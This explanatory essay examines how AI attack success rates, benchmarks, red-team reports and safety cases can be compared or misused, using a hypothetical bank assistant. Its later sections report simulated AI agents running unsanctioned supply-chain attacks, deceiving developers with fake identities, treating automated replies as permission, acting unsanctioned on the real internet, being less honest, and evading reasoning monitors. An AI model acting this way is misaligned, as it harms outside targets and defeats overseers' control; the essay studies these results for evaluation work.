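Developers' safety reports often omit details readers need to compare their figures. VentureBeat compared several reports and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test of the model's connections to other services, and Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models. An earlier VentureBeat comparison noted that Google had described Gemini 3's safety only as an improvement on previous models. Without the earlier rate and the size of the improvement, readers can't rank Gemini 3 against other systems.

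Even the most detailed report doesn't give a single attack success rate for each model. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending partly on where the model encountered the attack. For a company that wants an agent to browse the web, the browser result is more useful than an average that includes uses it doesn't plan.

A comparison is sometimes valid even when the systems faced different numbers of attempts. In the tests that Schneier on Security quotes, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while at least one of fifteen attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. Extra attempts can't lower a rate that counts any success, so Opus 5 must also have done better than Sol at one attempt. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with its predecessor allowed up to fifteen attempts against each model on the same benchmark, and the success rate fell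 from 5.5% to 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. These results support a ranking on Gray Swan's benchmark, if the scorer treats the models alike. The reversed order of Sol, Terra and Luna is a reason not to assume that the ranking holds for other attacks.

### When the scorer makes the difference

Even if two rates have comparable estimands, the scorer can make them misleading. Suppose attacks truly succeed at a rate α, and the scorer catches a share *c* of the successes but also wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures. On average, the reported rate is

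cα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the scorer is right about 80% of each system's replies. On the first system, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures:

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The second system looks much less safe, although the only difference is in the scorer's mistakes. Using more prompts would make the estimates of 0.46 and 0.60 more precise but would not correct those mistakes.

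Scorers can make more mistakes on one model than on another. One team of researchers found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive harmless way of replying that their scorers often mistook for a successful attack, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In their results, a scorer based on fixed rules gave the attack a 24% success rate against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the scorer, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the two models' ranking.

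Repeated attempts also multiply false alarms. If a system never gives a harmful reply but the scorer wrongly flags 1% of its replies at random, 392 attempts per request will produce at least one apparent success for 98% of requests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds signs of this problem in practice. It compared four automatic scorers with human judgements and found that the scorers often did little better than chance. In one example, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. The title overstates the case somewhat, because people labelled only replies that another automatic scorer had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easier to score. The correction ignores any successes that the scorer missed.

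Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, avoided that selection. They ran all 520 AdvBench requests against two older Meta models and gave the same replies to eight scorers. For the GCG attack, one of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand:

| Scorer | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
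| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human reader found hardly any difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer, partly because it missed many of the replies in which that model wrote fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look less safe, mostly because it flagged refusals of requests about bombs and other weapons. The other six scorers put the models within a percentage point of each other. Only the moderation tool's gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

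Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear, two scorers flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues counted a fake news story as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm, but counted steps towards making a weapon even if they wouldn't work. These criteria reflect one person's judgement, and another researcher might judge harm differently. Wan and colleagues did state their criteria, but of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

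The success rates that automated tools report also depend on the scorer. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular free program that attacks a model and reports a success rate for each type of attack. They ran two scorers on the same replies. The scorers disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. A company that updates its scanner could therefore get different success rates for the same model.

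### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

Some test requests can also turn out not to break the policies they were written to violate. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, with ten in each of 16 categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found several that look harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many were questions about whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, and lacked the details it would need to do it.

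Suppose a test contains ten requests, only one of which clearly breaks the policy. Two assistants both refuse that request, but the first answers the other nine and the second refuses them all. If every answer counts as a successful attack, the first has an attack success rate of 90% and the second 0%. Ranking them by these rates would mostly reward refusal, because they behaved identically on the only clear violation.

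Comparisons between categories are also weak because nobody has put their requests on a common scale of difficulty. If a model fails on 80% of requests about adult content and 20% of those about crime, the adult-content requests may have been easier to get past its safeguards. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what people ask a deployed system, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

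### A comparison the bank could defend

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what the test is meant to measure, choosing estimands that support the intended conclusion, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting the scorer's performance separately for each system and attack. Suppose the bank wants to replace its assistant and has two candidates. It could proceed as follows:

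1. It writes down the threat model from its red-team exercise and states what counts as success, which for balances is easy to check.
2. It draws up a list of goals and has someone who isn't involved in the purchase confirm that achieving each one would harm the bank or a customer.
3. It sets the number of attempts per goal, such as 1, 10 and 100, and reports the results for all three.
4. It gives testers equal time to adapt their attacks to each candidate. If they spend a week refining prompts against the first and then reuse them on the second, the second may look safer only because the prompts weren't made for it.
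5. It has people label a random sample of replies from each candidate, including replies that the scorer considers harmless, to estimate the scorer's errors.

The fifth step lets the bank correct the rates for scoring errors:

α = (reported rate − f) / (c − f)

For the two systems above, the corrected rates are (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 0.5, so the apparent difference disappears. Errors in the estimates of *c* and *f* add uncertainty to the corrected rates. The bank still needs enough goals to detect the difference it cares about, which can mean thousands when failures are rare.

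Very large differences in attack success rate can be interpreted with less caution. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the refusal-direction ablation attack succeeded far more often than the GCG attack under all eight scorers, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the scorer. Small gaps between rival products are the most likely to be caused by the test.

Few published results allow a reader to make such checks. Kaur examined nine public documents from AI developers and found only one measure reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* describes the same problem in academic papers. The company tracks more than 400 of them and often can't reproduce a reported rate without reconstructing details that most omit. The networking company Cisco has called on developers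 to document how settings such as reasoning modes and filters affect safety, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

A 2024 workshop paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, concluded that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Their later paper sets out conditions under which they can be. Kaur accepts their criticism of comparisons but defends benchmarks as a way to put an upper bound on one system's failure rate.

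Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible. Dziemian (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Each model's attack success rate depends on who attacked it and how persistently, but one confirmed success is enough to show that a model is not immune.

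## Using a result for a purpose it was not made for

An attack success rate can mislead even people who use it for its original purpose. The risk grows when someone quotes a result from one practice in another, because the new reader seldom sees the test conditions. Five such reuses are common, and each depends on a premise that the original test didn't establish, although further work sometimes can.

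### A benchmark score as a certificate

Suppose the developer of the bank's model advertises a high score on a public safety benchmark, and the bank concludes that its assistant is safe for customers.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds benchmarks, tried early on to stop people from using its results for a purpose they were not made for. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented 43,090 test prompts and warned that nobody should use this preliminary version to assess the safety of AI systems. They also withheld the names of the models they tested.

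Some of Vidgen and colleagues' reasons would also apply to a finished benchmark. Version 0.5 covered only an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. They caution that a good result doesn't automatically extend to customer service or financial advice, which is roughly the bank's business. The malicious users in the test knew little about AI and never tried to bypass a model's safeguards. The benchmark had no privacy tests, so it could not have detected a leaked balance. For simplicity, the team also left out the filters and safety instructions that a real product might have.

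Under MLCommons' rules for publishing scores, a company that adds new instructions to a tested model must present the modified system as untested. The bank wrote instructions for its assistant, so it can't claim the developer's score as its own. The rule resembles the scope on a certificate, but MLCommons enforces it by restricting the use of its trademarks, publicly correcting false claims and banning offenders.

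In December 2024, MLCommons released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, which tests twelve kinds of hazard with about 12,000 secret prompts and grades each system from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades are relative to a reference standard that MLCommons derived from freely available models. A system graded Good gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable replies as the reference, so if the reference failed on 2% of prompts, a Good system could fail on 3%. A bank can use the grade to help choose between models, but it can't determine from the grade whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable.

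Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute limit, which is fewer than 0.1% unacceptable replies. The bank's invented certification scheme uses the same limit, but an Excellent grade wouldn't show that the bank's system meets it. A system could give 11 unacceptable replies to 12,000 prompts and still be graded Excellent. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate was below 0.1%, it could give at most six, even if the prompts were independent. The grade would also describe the developer's system, without the bank's filter or balance tool.

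A certification scheme could close these gaps by adopting the benchmark as its test. The scheme's owner would add prompts about banking, set a maximum number of failures, and require a laboratory to test the bank's exact release. An independent body would then decide whether the release met the requirement.

### A clean red-team report as a certificate

After the bank repaired its balance tool, a second red team made 500 attempts to obtain another customer's balance and failed every time. The marketing department wants to announce that experts have found the assistant secure. To support that claim, the bank would need to know how strong an attack the team could mount, and to have decided beforehand how strong an attack the assistant must withstand.

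Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, deals with the second problem. Whoever applies for the certificate chooses the level of resistance in advance. A laboratory then looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them, and rates how much effort each attack takes. The rating adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. There are five levels of vulnerability analysis, and the total determines which of them the product can still meet:

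| Points that a successful attack needs | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | None |
| 10 to 13 | 1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | 1 to 3 |
| 20 to 24 | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | All five |

The bank's thief has two weeks (2 points) and some skill (3 points). Public information, an ordinary account and a standard laptop add no points. If his five-point attack works, the product fails at every level. Suppose instead that the only working attack takes an expert (6) a month (4) and requires sensitive design documents (7). That makes 17 points, so the product could get a certificate at level 3 but not at level 4.

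A Common Criteria laboratory can miss an attack, as a red team can, but a buyer of the certified product knows which attacker it is meant to resist and that the applicant didn't choose that attacker after seeing the results. The bank could do something similar by writing down the attacker's time, skills and access before the campaign, having someone check whether the red team finds faults planted in copies of the assistant, and leaving the decision to an independent body.

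Financial regulators in the European Union issue an attestation after red teaming, but it covers only how the test was conducted. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires institutions selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. This is the kind of campaign against live systems that the ECB's method describes. Under Article 26, the institution then gives the authority a summary of the findings, its repair plans and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority attests that the institution performed the test according to the requirements.

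A bank with two weaknesses and a bank with thirty can receive the same attestation, because it omits the number of findings. Leaving the number out makes sense, because a bank that needed a clean report would be tempted to hire a weak testing team. The attestation lets authorities in other member states accept the test without repeating it. The bank can truthfully tell customers that an authority has attested its test. To say that it is secure, the bank would also have to show that its repairs work and that the remaining weaknesses fall within a limit set beforehand.

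### A process certificate as evidence about a model

A certificate for an AI management system, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, is evidence about a supplier's procedures. A supplier may cite it to suggest that its model is well behaved, but that conclusion also requires evidence of how much good procedures improve the behaviour of a particular release.

Suppose 90% of releases from certified companies met the bank's limit on harmful replies, compared with 70% from other companies. The certificate would be useful evidence, but one in ten of the certified companies' releases would still exceed the limit. Somebody would first have to collect such figures. Careful companies are also probably more likely to seek certificates, so the difference might come from the companies' existing habits. In that case, making a careless company get certified would improve its products less than the figures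 suggest.

Test records can supply the premise more directly. If the supplier's procedure requires every release to pass a product test, an auditor can check the records to confirm that this release passed. The bank then relies on the test result, and the process certificate gives it some reason to trust the record.

Vaguer references to standards support even less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" emerging risk management standards, including ISO 42001. This means that some of the ideas came from those standards. A customer would be wrong to read it as a claim of certification, because it doesn't mean that anyone outside the company checked whether OpenAI follows ISO 42001.

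### A simulation result as a forecast

On 28 September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that others depend on. AISI gave OpenAI's models a security test in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

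Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI narrowed the written scope to named, local parts of the simulation, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

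AISI tested Astra with the classifiers designed to block attacks on outsiders switched off, so the 29.2% result does not show how often Astra will attack outsiders when companies give it security jobs. According to OpenAI, AISI switched the classifiers off in an earlier test to measure underlying capability. Anyone forecasting what happens in deployment has to account for the safeguards.

Suppose a company gives Astra 10,000 security tasks a year. A simple forecast of the number of completed attacks is

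N × s × r × m

where *N* is the number of tasks, *s* the share that offer a similar opportunity to attack, *r* the rate of attacks in such tasks, and *m* the share of attacks that the safeguards miss. If *s* is 1%, *r* is 29.2% and *m* is 1%, the company should expect about 0.3 attacks a year. If *s* and *m* are both 10%, it should expect about 29. AISI's result supplies only a value for *r*, and even that may change outside the simulation.

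AISI considers this last point the main limitation, because Astra may have detected that its surroundings were artificial, which could have made it more or less likely to attack. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. That is a much weaker claim than a forecast of how often the model would attempt it.

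One of those incidents happened during an earlier cyber evaluation that AISI ran with live internet access. AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 events and says that two involved Sol and the rest involved another company's models. AISI later examined why one of those models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. The incident shows that models sometimes take unauthorised action on the real internet, but it doesn't show how often Astra would. The classifiers were off for Sol in that test too.

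OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that, overall, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This appears to contradict AISI's result, but both findings could be true, since a model can improve on average and still become worse in one kind of situation. A company that wants Astra to work on open-source software should pay more attention to AISI's test, while one that wants it to sort invoices may reasonably give OpenAI's broader average more weight. Neither company has a forecast of how Astra will behave in its own work until somebody tests Astra with its safeguards on, in similar tasks, or counts what monitors find after release.

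AISI published a similar result in December 2026. Its Zero Energy range simulates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research domain in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra.

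Several conditions made the attack easier. The models' safeguards were off, no people or AI systems were defending the network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI acknowledged that the models could have done better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide.

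Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told readers not to take the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also urges organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. The two positions are consistent, because faster repairs can be worthwhile even if the chance of such an attack is modest.

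The Zero Energy result is also relevant to Common Criteria ratings, which give an attack more points if it needs an expert and a long time. If an amateur can rent the expertise for $168 and finish within a day, an attack on the same weakness should score lower than it did when the laboratory rated it. One experiment on a simulated network isn't enough to revise the ratings, but a product certified several years ago may no longer resist the attackers that its certificate describes.

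The British government gave a more general warning when AISI published its first trends report in December 2025. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the trends report describes what systems can do in controlled tests and is not a prediction or an assessment of current real-world risks.

### A precaution as a finding

Developers sometimes treat a model as dangerous before they know whether it is. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

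In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks, although it lacked definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it applied stricter controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the evidence at that point as preliminary.

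The August decision doesn't prove that Astra had Critical capability, because a cautious company would act long before it was fairly sure. If leaving a Critical model without extra controls would be 50 times as bad as applying the controls needlessly, they are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Outsiders can therefore infer that OpenAI thought the danger serious enough to justify the controls, but not that it thought Critical capability likely.

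Counts of pauses can be misread in the same way. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, staff should pause an activity if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A pause can therefore follow either a real breach or a false alarm that took longer than that to rule out. Counting every pause as an incident could make a developer look less safe because it pauses more readily.

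A precaution becomes a finding only when someone defines the capability, tests for it and reports the results. The August statement was mainly a reason for controls. By September, OpenAI had stated that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which is a claim about the model that outsiders can examine and dispute.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had more evidence behind it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had performed worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about its actions and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to the Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The comparison with the previous model was enough to justify holding back the new one, but it could not have shown that the previous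 model was safe.

### How a safety case combines the evidence

A release decision usually needs more than one kind of result, and a safety case is a way to combine them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as a way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough, meaning that the systems don't pose unacceptable risk.

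A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into parts, and includes an argument that the parts together are sufficient to establish the claim. Each part needs evidence and the assumptions that connect the evidence to it.

Suppose the bank calls the repaired assistant release 3.3 and wants to claim that it is acceptably safe for customers who have logged in to ask about their accounts and cards. Its safety case might contain these parts:

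| Part of the claim | Evidence | Practice | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies are rare enough | No harmful reply in 2,995 conversations with release 3.2 | Certification | The repair didn't change the assistant's other replies |
| One customer can't obtain another's balance | Inspection of the repaired tool, and a failed second campaign | Operational red teaming | The assistant has no other route to balances |
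| The assistant understands customers in financial distress at least as well as the old one did | Replies from both releases to the same 800 conversations | Research evaluation | The scorer treats both releases alike |
| Staff can stop the assistant quickly if it fails | A drill in which testers plant a false leak | Operational red teaming | Somebody qualified is on duty at night |

The bank can use each of these results without changing what it means. The red team's report supports a statement about balances, and the comparison supports a statement about two releases. The bank doesn't need to treat the report as certification of the whole assistant or use the comparison to predict how many customers will complain.

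Putting the evidence in one table also makes gaps easier to see. The certificate, the red team's report and the research paper could each look satisfactory if read separately. In the table, a reviewer can see that the certificate applied to release 3.2 but the repair created release 3.3, so relying on the first row means assuming that the repair had no side effects. The bank can justify that assumption by showing that engineers changed only the check on who is logged in, or it can pay the laboratory to run the conversations again.

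A claim that depends on four parts can be less certain than any one of them. If the bank gives each part a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true may be as low as 80%. Extra layers of protection can help, but, like repeated red-team campaigns, they add little if they all miss the same problems.

A precautionary designation can also serve as an assumption in a safety case. AISI has published a template for "inability" arguments, which show that a system lacks a dangerous capability, and an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A developer that can't rule out a capability should give up the inability argument, assume that the model has the capability, and show that the safeguards are good enough. This requires tests with the safeguards on, whereas tests with them off can support an inability argument.

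### OpenAI's proposal and the problem of assumptions

OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

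The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training runs. They combine research evaluation, certification and red teaming, though OpenAI doesn't present them that way. Under the proposal, developers should track whether models recognise tests, which is research. They should also set thresholds that would block a run, which are requirements fixed in advance, as in certification. Finally, they should red-team the isolated environments that hold the models, using versions of the model from the training run itself. The guidelines don't cover the use of models inside the company or their release to customers, so a safety case for a training run can't serve as one for a product.

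The company's own managers would make the decision. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, published on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior people would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Delay had the opposite effect under the 1938 American drug law. *Certified Safe* notes that the law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, so a slow review helped the manufacturer.

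By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by OpenAI, describes several layers of protection and says teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the company's containment. It also says frontier training should run without live internet access.

Barnett and Thiergart identified the weak point of such cases in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They argue that evaluations rest on assumptions that developers often leave unstated, and that regulation should require developers to declare and justify them. For tests of an existing model, three of these assumptions matter especially:

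1. The developer has thought of all the important threats. The bank's 520 prompts, for example, tell it nothing about leaked balances.
2. The test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger. AISI's simulation has to resemble the situations in which Astra would work.
3. The testers have brought out the model's full abilities. Four days of testing may not be enough.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. They would have regulators halt development if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions adequately. The second condition, which is much more demanding, prevents a developer from benefiting from its own ignorance, because a poor test that found no danger would no longer count in the developer's favor. It could also stop a great deal of frontier AI development, perhaps for years. Whether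 halting that development is worthwhile depends on how bad the undetected dangers might be, which an evaluation with unjustified assumptions can't show.

The second condition would be easier for the bank to meet. Its engineers can list every tool the assistant uses, and the assistant's worst plausible failure is far less serious. The bank could justify most of its assumptions in a few weeks and treat the rest as reasons for closer monitoring.

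OpenAI has made some of its claims specific enough for outsiders to examine. In November, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion (working covertly against the developer's intentions), that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

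The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model could subvert its developers without leaving signs in its reasoning, testers might see no attempts because they couldn't recognise them. OpenAI has reported that Astra-class models could evade the monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to. For its case to hold, OpenAI must also assume that a model won't do this without being told to, or that some other monitor would catch it.

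OpenAI's documents show how easily a null result can become a stronger claim. Its safety overview reports that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning in ordinary text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that some of the company's claims about what Astra can't do, including this kind of concealment, lack justification. The objection is sound wherever OpenAI concludes that Astra can't do something because it hasn't seen Astra do it, since that conclusion requires evidence that the tests would have revealed the ability. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

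### "They are all the same tests"

Practitioners might find the distinction between research evaluation, certification and red teaming artificial or bureaucratic, especially if one set of transcripts can serve all three purposes. The same people often do all three with the same software. A Common Criteria laboratory attacks products in order to certify them. AISI files its Astra report under "Red Team", yet the report compares rates across three models, as a research paper would.

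The objection is right about the tools, and a well-planned exercise can serve more than one purpose. The bank could freeze a release, have a laboratory run 2,995 secret conversations, and finalize the count. It could also run the same conversations on a rival assistant, if it had planned a large enough comparison. Then it could give the transcripts to a red team to investigate anything suspicious. The order matters because a red team that went first would probably prompt repairs, and the count has to apply to the repaired release.

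But the purposes sometimes require incompatible choices. If the red team in this sequence finds a leak, the engineers should repair it immediately, and the bank's count then applies to a release it no longer uses. Researchers want to publish their prompts so that others can check the work, while a certifier may need to keep them secret. Vidgen and colleagues published every prompt in version 0.5, but acknowledged that models might learn the answers in training, and considered withholding some prompts in future. They also left specialised terms out of the prompts to make them safe to publish, which made the test less effective.

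Even when no such conflict arises, the distinction matters for what people say afterwards. One test can support three statements, each with its own premises, but a team that wants to make all three has to plan for them before it starts, because it can't recover a missing comparison or pass mark from the transcripts alone.

### The 520 clean prompts, stated three ways

A researcher could report the bank's original test like this:

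> We sent 520 published adversarial prompts to the assistant, once each, with the bank's instructions and filter in place. The scorer marked no reply as harmful. If the prompts were independent draws from a larger set of similar prompts, the rate of replies marked harmful in that set would be below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. We did not compare the assistant with another system.

She should add how many prompts the filter stopped, so that nobody mistakes the result for a finding about the model. If the prompts came in groups with similar wording, she should also raise the bound.

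A certifier working under the invented scheme would have to write something less welcome to the bank:

> The bank's test does not show that release 3.2 meets the limit of one harmful reply per thousand adversarial conversations. The scheme does not accept results that the applicant produced with prompts it chose itself, and 520 conversations are too few for this limit. We have not issued a certificate based on this test.

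Under a looser scheme that accepted the bank's own test, the same 520 replies could have supported a favourable decision.

The security team's version is the shortest:

> These 520 prompts failed as written. Nobody revised the prompts that nearly worked, and none was designed to obtain another customer's balance. We found no weakness to repair, and we have not assessed whether a thief with an ordinary account could succeed.

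If a red team obtained the second customer's balance of £4,317.22 from the same release the next morning, all three statements would still be true.
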